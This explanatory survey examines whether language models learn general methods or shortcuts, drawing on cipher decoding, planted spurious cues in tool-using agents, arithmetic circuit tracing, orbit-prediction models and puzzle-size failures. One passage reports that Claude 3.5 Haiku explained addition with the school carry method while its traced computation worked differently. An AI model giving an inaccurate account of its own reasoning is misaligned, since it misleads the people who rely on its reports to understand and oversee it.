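A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. If the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, encoding at shift k adds k to each letter's number and subtracts 26 if the result is above 25. The table shows the word STONE at shifts 13 and 12.

| Letter | Number | Shift 13 | Code | Shift 12 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
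| S | 18 | 31 − 26 = 5 | F | 30 − 26 = 4 | E |
| T | 19 | 32 − 26 = 6 | G | 31 − 26 = 5 | F |
| O | 14 | 27 − 26 = 1 | B | 26 − 26 = 0 | A |
| N | 13 | 26 − 26 = 0 | A | 25 | Z |
| E | 4 | 17 | R | 16 | Q |

Decoding subtracts k, then adds 26 if the result is negative. The F in FGBAR gives 5 − 13 + 26 = 18, which is S. The E in EFAZQ gives 4 − 12 + 26 = 18, which is also S. A person who can decode one of these words can decode the other.

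The one real difference between shift 13 and shift 12 is that shift 13 undoes itself, because two shifts of 13 add up to 26 and return each letter to where it started (*An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics*, 2026). Someone who moves the letters in the wrong direction therefore still gets the right answer at shift 13, but not at shift 12.

People use some of the 25 shifts far more than others. People on online forums use shift 13, or ROT13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Shift 3, which Julius Caesar used, and shift 1 often appear in explanations of how codes work. In C4, a large public collection of web text, shift 13 is over 100 times as common as shift 12.

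### Peaks at the common shifts

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked two OpenAI models to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each cipher shift. The prompt gave the shift and an example, and the models had to answer directly, without tools.

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | 21% | 51% |
| Each of the other 21 | 0% | under 3% |

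With 100 sentences per shift, luck does not explain these differences. A threshold on a single ability doesn't either, because GPT-4 would then do no better on harder shifts than on easier ones. Shift 2 needs more counting than shift 1 and less than shift 3, yet GPT-4 failed almost every sentence at shift 2 and decoded most sentences at shifts 1 and 3.

Sorting results also suggest that performance depends on familiarity. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Reversing an order is not hard in itself, since GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending (82%) and descending (80%) order, and web text mentions those two orders about equally often.

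Frequency in C4 does not fully explain GPT-4's results. Shift 13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better at shifts 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents than C4.

A model that has seen a lot of shift-13 text could have learned its letter pairs, or even whole coded words. Those pairs give correct answers at shift 13, so relying on them is a brittle heuristic rather than a spurious association. The spurious association is between fluency and correctness. Models learn by predicting the next word, and in ordinary text a likely sentence is often the right continuation, but how likely a sentence sounds has no bearing on whether it correctly decodes a cipher. The association is easiest to see in errors. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded at shift 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait,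 we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Bayes' rule shows how fluency can matter even in a task with only one right answer:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) · P(answer).

With a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor makes no difference. A model that decodes the cipher only approximately gives several answers a first factor above zero, and may then output the more probable sentence. In line with this, GPT-4's accuracy at shift 13 fell from 51% on likely sentences to 13% on unlikely ones. The researchers made the unlikely sentences by replacing words and shuffling the order.

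*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of both processes in one answer. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" at shift 3, GPT-4o described the method correctly and answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should have been "rakibo". The model got the first two letters of that word right and then produced an English word instead.

### Changing the rule to test the skill

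Shift 12 is a counterfactual variant of shift 13, meaning a familiar-looking task with a changed rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is an early description of this kind of test. It treats a task as a function that turns an input into an output under certain background conditions, then changes the conditions but keeps the reasoning procedure. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. A model with a general method of addition should do about equally well in both bases, while one that has mostly learned base-ten results should do worse in base nine.

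Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks. In one, a programming language numbers list positions from one instead of zero. In another, the knights and bishops swap places at the start of a chess game. GPT-4 and three other models mostly beat chance on the changed tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Models relying on pure recall would not have beaten chance, and models using a fully general method should not have lost so much accuracy.

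A model could also fail a changed task because it ignored the new rule. To check this, the researchers asked an easier question under the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base nine (it is 20). Even if a model passes this check, the changed task may be harder than the original. Shift ciphers help with this problem because the number of places each letter must move is known for every shift.

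### Recall, fluency and slips in the working

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) used this to separate three influences on accuracy. If a model makes random slips while counting, accuracy should fall as the number of steps rises. A decoder can undo shift 25 by moving one place forward, so shift k takes k or 26 − k steps per letter, whichever is smaller, and shift 13 takes the most. With a 1% chance of error per step, for example, a model would correctly decode 93% of seven-letter words at shift 1 or 25, but 43% at shift 12 and 40% at shift 13. If the model relies on memorisation, accuracy should instead peak at shift 13. If answer probability matters, the model should decode likely words more accurately than unlikely ones at the same shift.

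The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on seven-letter strings ranging from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it had to answer at once, but its average rose to 32% when it was prompted to write out the decoded letters one by one. With this prompt, its accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12 and recovered towards shift 25, with another peak at 13, and it decoded likely words more accurately than unlikely ones. In a regression, answer probability, the shift's frequency in web text and the number of steps each had a highly significant effect. The other two models showed similar trends.

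Comparing the letters GPT-4 wrote down with its final answers shows where the peak came from. Each row covers 100 words.

| Words | Written letters correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, shift 4 | 26 | 53 |
| Likely, shift 13 | 16 | 70 |
| Unlikely, shift 4 | 21 | 8 |
| Unlikely, shift 13 | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4's written working was worse at shift 13 than at shift 4, as expected with more steps, but its final answers were better. For 55 of the 100 likely words at shift 13, it wrote down wrong letters but still gave the right word. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had a second, memorised route from the coded word to the answer. The peak at shift 13 is unlikely to come mainly from the shift being the same in both directions, since that would improve the written letters too. With unlikely words at shift 4, GPT-4 worked out 21 words correctly but gave a different final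 answer for 14 of them.

Writing out the steps still helped GPT-4. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy dropped back to about the level without any working. When they gave it the same task with numbers instead of letters, it was nearly perfect, so it could do the required arithmetic. Listing each letter's number in the prompt improved accuracy, but accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13, so converting between letters and numbers was only part of the difficulty. GPT-4's near-zero scores at uncommon shifts therefore depended on the form of the task, and an evaluator who concluded from them that it lacked the underlying skill would have been wrong.

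McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the original experiments to five models and found the same effects of probability. They claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot do them. The distinction matters for agents because an agent that can run Python can decode any shift cipher with a line or two of code.

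### The peaks in newer models

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version of o1 did about equally well at shifts 12 and 13 when the decoded sentence was likely, but better at shift 13 when the sentence was less likely. Its overall accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely.

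The easy sentences had hidden the difference because o1 scored close to the maximum at both shifts. Even where its accuracy was similar, o1 used far more reasoning tokens at shift 12 than at shift 13. It also used far more to join the second letters of a list of words than the first letters, although it got at least 99.9% right on both letter tasks.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the 625 words, and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded all but ten (98.4%). Even if o3-mini made no errors at shifts 1, 3 and 13, it still decoded 98.2% of the words at the other shifts, so the gap was at most 1.8 points. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's gap could be as large as 23 points.

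However, these were all likely words, and o1 also showed no clear gap on likely text. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The best of them no longer show large peaks on easy text, but whether current models still show smaller peaks on unlikely text is an open question. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) gave several current chatbots a message at shift 13 and concluded that even the fast ones can read such text. This doesn't answer the question, because a model that had memorised only shift 13 could also have read the message.

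Models can fail cipher tests for reasons unrelated to their ability to decode. In Sweigart's test, a safety filter paused the chat with Claude Opus 4.6. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a prompt that first asked for a problem-solving strategy cut o3-mini's score from 98.4% to 24.6%, mainly because its answers came in the wrong format. Answer keys can also be wrong. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which rates ROT13 as easy and other shifts as medium, gives CIPHER as the solution to NWTPYE at shift 11, but the correct solution is CLIENT. The error may be only in the paper's description, but a grader using that key would mark every correct answer wrong.

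### A cue planted during training

Nobody varied how much shift-13 text GPT-4 saw in training, so the link between frequency and accuracy is only a correlation. Researchers who train their own model can control its training data. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a network trained on over 250,000 prompts, each with its own random letter-substitution cipher. There are about 4 × 10^26 possible ciphers and none was common in training, so the network could not memorise them. Training instead favoured a general method, and the network learned to work out each new substitution from the examples in the prompt.

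Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, by contrast, planted a misleading regularity. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with access to web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where search usually helps, and 500 maths problems, where running code usually helps. The agent attempted each question eight times, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Training then made the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

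In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the questions of one kind. For factual questions, the cue was a line reading "Source: WEB_INDEX_742", a tag reading REFERENCE, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these had any bearing on whether a search was needed. But the cue was present every time a search on a factual question earned a reward, and it never appeared in a maths problem. The agent therefore could not learn from the training data that only the question mattered.

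The researchers then moved the cue to maths problems, where searching is useless. They gave the agent each problem with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. The table shows the difference in percentage points. The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school-level word problems.

| Cue | Problems | Untrained model | Trained without the cue | Trained with the cue |
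|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB_INDEX_742 | DeepMath | −0.2 | −0.3 | +19.9 |
| WEB_INDEX_742 | GSM8K | +0.1 | +1.4 | +39.2 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | −0.2 | +1.5 | +21.7 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | +0.4 | +1.8 | +9.5 |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 0.0 | +1.0 | +7.7 |
| REFERENCE | GSM8K | +0.2 | +1.4 | +20.1 |

The two control columns are close to zero, so neither the wording of the cue nor the training alone made the agent search. The large increases appeared only when the cue had accompanied factual questions in training.

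### Why no link formed with Python

The researchers also planted cues that suggest programming, such as the first line of a Python script, in the maths problems. Agents trained on these problems did not start running Python on factual questions much more often than the controls did. The largest increase was 5.2 points, but the same cue produced an increase of 4.1 points in an agent that had never seen it in training.

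Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths problems stayed at 45–50%. They swapped the cues between the two kinds of question to check whether the wording of the cues also mattered.

| Cue planted in | Cue suggests search | Cue suggests code |
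|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (accuracy rose) | Search on maths: +7.7 to +39.2 | Search on maths: 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Maths problems (accuracy flat) | Python on factual questions: −1.2 to +2.2 | Python on factual questions: −0.3 to +5.2 |

A strong link formed only when the agent was learning to use the tool and the cue's wording suited the tool. The top row is good evidence that wording matters, since both cells have the same task and tool. The evidence about competence is weaker, because maths with Python differs from factual questions with search in many ways. The model could already solve about 90% of the GSM8K problems before training, so it may often have done maths without Python. If so, the cue seldom accompanied a rewarded Python call, and a link had little chance to form. The researchers do not report how often the agent used Python on maths problems. Training it for longer, until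 using Python raised its maths accuracy, would be a more direct test.

The link also depended on how reliable the cue was. With the answer-tag cue, the increase on DeepMath was 21.7 points when every training question with the cue was factual, 11.7 points when 80% were, and zero when 70% were. This looks like a sharp threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because each condition had only one training run.

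Penalising tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary reduced the cue's effect to 0.3 points or less. The agent then almost never searched on maths problems, with or without the cue. But it may have learned only that searching on maths problems is penalised, and the cue might still influence it on other kinds of question.

### Skill and shortcut in the same agent

The agent became better at answering factual questions during the same training that taught it to search in response to a spurious cue. A success can therefore reflect both a general ability and a spurious association. Training reinforces whatever accompanies right answers, so a skill has to produce some right answers before a cue can become attached to it. GPT-4 also had both, since it could do the cipher's arithmetic with numbers but relied partly on memory at shift 13. Similarly, a model that has memorised a software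 repository may still be able to repair unfamiliar code.

Such a shortcut can easily go unnoticed in accuracy scores. With the WEB_INDEX_742 cue, the agent searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems instead of 0.9%, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower, presumably because it could ignore useless search results. With the answer-tag cue, accuracy fell 11.8 points, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The agent searched on only 9.5% of those problems, so the searches cannot explain the whole loss.

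Even the strongest planted cue triggered a search on less than half of the problems, so the cues did not produce all-or-nothing results. The cipher results were much closer to all-or-nothing, possibly because a memorised letter table can be all a model needs to decode a message, while a cue only makes one action more likely.

An evaluator can detect a shortcut by moving the cue to the wrong kind of task, as Yang and colleagues did. Measuring how much of the skill depends on the cue requires a different test, in which the evaluator removes the cue from tasks of the right kind. The paper's tables do not show how these agents did on factual questions without the cue.

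*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of the second kind on newer models, which had to infer features of a language from sentences paired with English translations. In plain text, the models often recognised the language, and the content of the examples made little difference to their accuracy. The researchers then enciphered the language, which cut Gemma 4's recognition rate from 64% to zero and Qwen3.6's from 58% to under 1%. With the language enciphered, shuffling 128 sentence pairs so that the translations no longer matched lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Gemma 4 and 6.1 for Qwen3.6. Both models could therefore learn something from the examples, but this hardly showed when they could recognise the language.

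## What models learn when they add numbers and predict orbits

In the cipher experiments, researchers inferred a model's method from which answers it got right and wrong. Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can look for the method more directly, by changing one part of the computation and seeing whether the answer changes. Arithmetic and planetary orbits suit this work because each has a short rule that covers every case, so researchers know what they should find if a model has learned it.

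### Subtraction with a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each model had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" immediately, without writing out any steps. Llama 3 8B receives every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

The researchers found the responsible parts by activation patching, which has three steps:

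1. They gave the model a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of every component.
2. They gave it "226 − 68 =" and overwrote the activity of one component with the recorded value.
3. They measured how far the probability of the right answer, 158, fell and that of the other answer, 38, rose.

A large change means the component matters. A few components copied the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. The model got most answers right when the researchers left only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those 16 layers working normally and held the rest at their average activity.

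A neuron here is a single value that the network computes and then uses to raise or lower the probabilities of possible answers. Most of the important neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. It takes several neurons to determine an answer. For example, if one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely and another does the same for results that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, and a third neuron could decide between them. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to types of pattern they had defined by hand.

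Removing neurons confirmed that the patterns matter. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The loss was only partial because the remaining rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons of several types that fit the same problem. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero both early and late in training, so the heuristics had not replaced an earlier, more general method.

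Llama 3 8B had rules for the problems it got wrong. These problems had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. At low temperature, this small shortfall could easily make the model fail one subtraction every time and solve a similar one every time, even if a person would call them equally hard.

### One rule or many

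Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a quite different account of addition in three mid-sized models. The paper found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that combines steady growth with repeating cycles. According to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, one cycle repeats every ten numbers and tracks the last digit, while another repeats every two and separates even from odd numbers. Moving a number's representation to another point on the helix changed the model's answer accordingly.

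Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines positions on the cycles much as one adds angles. On a dial with ten marks, for example, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Their sum, 540°, is the same position as 180°, which is the mark for 5, the last digit of 15.

The same operation works for every pair of numbers, so it looks more like a general method than a bag of heuristics. But the two accounts may be partly compatible. A network that adds on a helix still has to turn positions into an answer, and neurons that respond to ranges or to even numbers could do that. Nikankin and colleagues regard repeating cycles as one part of a larger mechanism. Their categories depend on patterns that people can recognise, so the researchers could have missed a common structure behind those patterns.

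Anthropic's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of its smaller models, gives a good example of rules that combine into something close to a general method. The researchers replaced parts of the network with more interpretable parts trained to imitate them, a technique that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. This let them follow "features", patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, from the question to the answer.

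To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two paths at once. One approximated the sum and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other found only the exact last digit, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

Neither path adds well alone, but together they give the right answer whenever the approximate path is off by less than five and the last digit is right. Adding one-digit numbers takes a table of only 100 entries, which schoolchildren also memorise. A method made of heuristics can therefore be robust if its parts cover all the cases and each is accurate enough.

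When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it gave the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The traced computation shows no such step. Haiku had learned to explain addition from text that explains it, but had learned to add in a different way.

### The same feature in a journal citation

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts with no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next entry was likely to be minute 45. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

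Haiku could also use such a result as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 favoured the answer 9 by default, but they also fed into the computation of 27.

The feature's reuse in a table and a citation is strong evidence against a spurious association with the form of a written sum. The feature alone is not general, because a rule for 6 and 9 doesn't help with 7 and 8; only the whole set of rules is general. If one entry in the model's table of last digits were wrong, the model would fail on every sum that needed that entry, in every context, and succeed on the others.

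The researchers found the citation and the astronomical table by looking for texts in which the feature was active, which cannot show how often it stays inactive when a text calls for addition. A model with a complete addition table could still fail because it doesn't recognise that it should add, and how Haiku recognises this is unknown. The traces also come from an imitation of the network, so the interventions, such as the one that changed the year, are better evidence than the diagrams.

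### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Both can predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also gives other quantities, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet.

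Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than a prediction that repeats the previous position.

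The researchers then trained the network further (fine-tuned it) on a new task, predicting the force on the planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They next fine-tuned it on about 9,000 varied systems and took five samples of 1,000 predicted forces. They ran symbolic regression on each sample, searching for a short formula that fit the numbers.

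| Source of the forces | Recovered formula for F, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not include the distance. The search can work, because it recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

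Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. This conclusion has weaker support than the claim that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law. All five samples were random draws from the same test set, and a formula search applied to inaccurate predictions can easily return a different formula each time.

### Measuring inductive bias

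A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in certain ways when it has few examples. To measure it, Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. In each dataset, the number to predict was a different simple function of the planet's true state, meaning the masses and the relative position and velocity. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset D and compared its predictions m_D for pairs of orbits x and y:

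I(x, y) = −average over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(y)]².

If the network generalises from the true state, every copy should make similar predictions for two orbits in similar states, so the value of I should be close to zero. Orbits in very different states should usually get different predictions. The researchers compared the network's values of I with those of a predictor that had the true state. The two sets agreed poorly, so the network often treated similar states as different and different states as similar.

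A transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. On new tasks, it was more likely to treat two different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. It had apparently learned enough about the board to predict legal moves and less about the rest.

The same Othello experiments show a weakness in the measure. On this measure, the trained transformer was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71) and worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 against 0.84). Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both to judge which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. A model can therefore score poorly for inductive bias and still have learned a lot that is useful for new tasks.

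Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, and asked for the remaining values. The models' answers were mostly poor, but the test used only five solar systems and the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the results are little evidence about whether the models could apply Newton's law.

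### Kepler's method and a damaged network

The network's design may explain part of the failure. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. Before training, it represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, it represented space crudely, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

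Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. They then used a linear probe to look for physical quantities in the network. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal values, fitted to match a known quantity. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity the probe explained.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
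|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A network given only two past positions computed something very close to Newton's force. Given 100, it fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and predicted the orbit more accurately. Fitting an ellipse works for every orbit of a single planet around a sun and fails only when the task changes, so it is hardly a brittle heuristic here. However, Liu and colleagues' setting was simpler than the original because every sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

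Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to its internal values. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw coordinates and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance, which was part of what the test was supposed to measure.

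Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a simulated supernova, where the original network predicted badly, the probe's average error was 140%, while the fully fine-tuned network's was 18%. The fine-tuned network had learned the new task from the new examples, so its success was no evidence that the original network had understood the explosion.

This objection is strong but doesn't fully answer the evidence against the orbit model. Internò and colleagues blame fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass, but star masses varied up to tenfold across the 9,000 systems used for the force-law test. The formula they recovered from their own probe has a 1/r² term and a remainder, so it only approximates Newton's. Vafa and colleagues also note that a probe may find information the network doesn't use. Whether the network can use what it has stored matters for predicting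 success on new tasks, and a gentler way of adapting the network would test this more fairly.

Agents can also find the correct law without predicting well, or the reverse. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) places agents in simulated worlds that alter the physics of familiar problems. In five trials with an altered law of air resistance, all the agents' predictions passed, but only one agent found the right exponent. In five trials where gravity fell off with distance to the power of about 2.3 instead of 2, four agents found the exponent, but only one predicted the motion accurately over a long period. The experiment is unfinished, with 20 altered-physics trials completed so far, so these rates could change a lot.

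### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Examiners usually test a person's understanding with a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and may not for language models. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus for the same reason, so one question can reveal the whole misunderstanding.

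The correct interpretation of a concept is a function that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. If a model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's, a keystone works for the model too. If they differ, a model can pass the keystone and still apply the concept wrongly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A good exam score still predicts the score on similar exam questions, but it predicts performance on other uses of the concept less reliably.

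The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. The table shows how often the models made mistakes when using concepts they had defined correctly, and the results of two automated checks on a slightly larger set of models.

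| Test | Published rate | Share of wrong or inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging the model's own example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

The two columns differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate wherever guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 1 means the model did no better than chance. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this looks like a way to inflate the numbers. The doubling is a reasonable way to compare a model with guessing, but a score of 0.55 does not mean that models got most of the examples wrong.

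A more serious problem is that the paper has no measured human baseline. It assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, and supports this with examples of errors that such people would not make. But many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. Giving the same tasks to people who had passed the definition question would show how much of the 40% is specific to models.

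Mancoridis and colleagues describe the last row of the table as a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, they argue, either the answer or the judgement must show a misunderstanding. But an occasional slip would also count as a misunderstanding, as would failing to write a wrong answer when instructed to. Repeating each question several times would separate slips from stable errors.

The LessWrong reply describes the test in which models judge their own examples as more interesting, and raises the question of whether inconsistency declines with larger models or written reasoning. The original results suggest that reasoning may help, since models trained to reason at length were among the most consistent. The published inconsistency rate was 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, against 0.64 for GPT-4o. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 39% of its generated examples and 52% of its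 edits wrong, so its errors look more like the result of a consistent but mistaken rule than like random slips. All these models are now well behind the best, so the rates can't be used to judge current systems.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* page now has results for individual questions, covering 4,023 items and 11 models. Such data could show whether models fail on the same concepts or on different ones. So far, only 15% of the model-item pairs have a result, which is fewer than two models per item on average. One item, which asks for a line of dialogue to add to a blog post, has a solve rate of 0%, but with so few answers, that could easily be due to chance.

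## Puzzles solved at one size and failed at another

Defining a rhyme scheme and writing a line that rhymes are different tasks, so a model may do one and fail the other for many reasons. Puzzles that come in several sizes allow a closer comparison, because the rules stay the same and only the number of pieces changes. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four such puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely debated paper from Apple.

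| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another of three, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
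| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The researchers mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, comparing versions that reason at length before answering with versions that don't. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move failed the attempt. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

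With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and made its first error at about the fourth move. The River Crossing prompt included a complete solution for two pairs to show the answer format, so three pairs was the first size the model had to work out for itself.

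On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves) and soon solved nothing. Near that point they wrote less reasoning than on smaller puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models lack problem-solving skills that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

### One error in a hundred moves

A model can collapse in this way without lacking a skill. Suppose it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves. Its chance of getting all L moves right is p^L, which falls quickly as L grows.

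| Puzzle | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | 90% | 99% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 disks | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves most five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles but only about one in 29,000 ten-disk puzzles. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the model seems to hit a sharp limit in ability even though its accuracy on each move stays the same.

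The same error rate cannot explain the failures on River Crossing, because a model with that rate would complete the 11 moves 90% of the time. To fail almost every time, a model must make far more errors per move. With an error rate of 25%, for example, it would make its first error on the fourth move on average and have a 4% chance of finishing.

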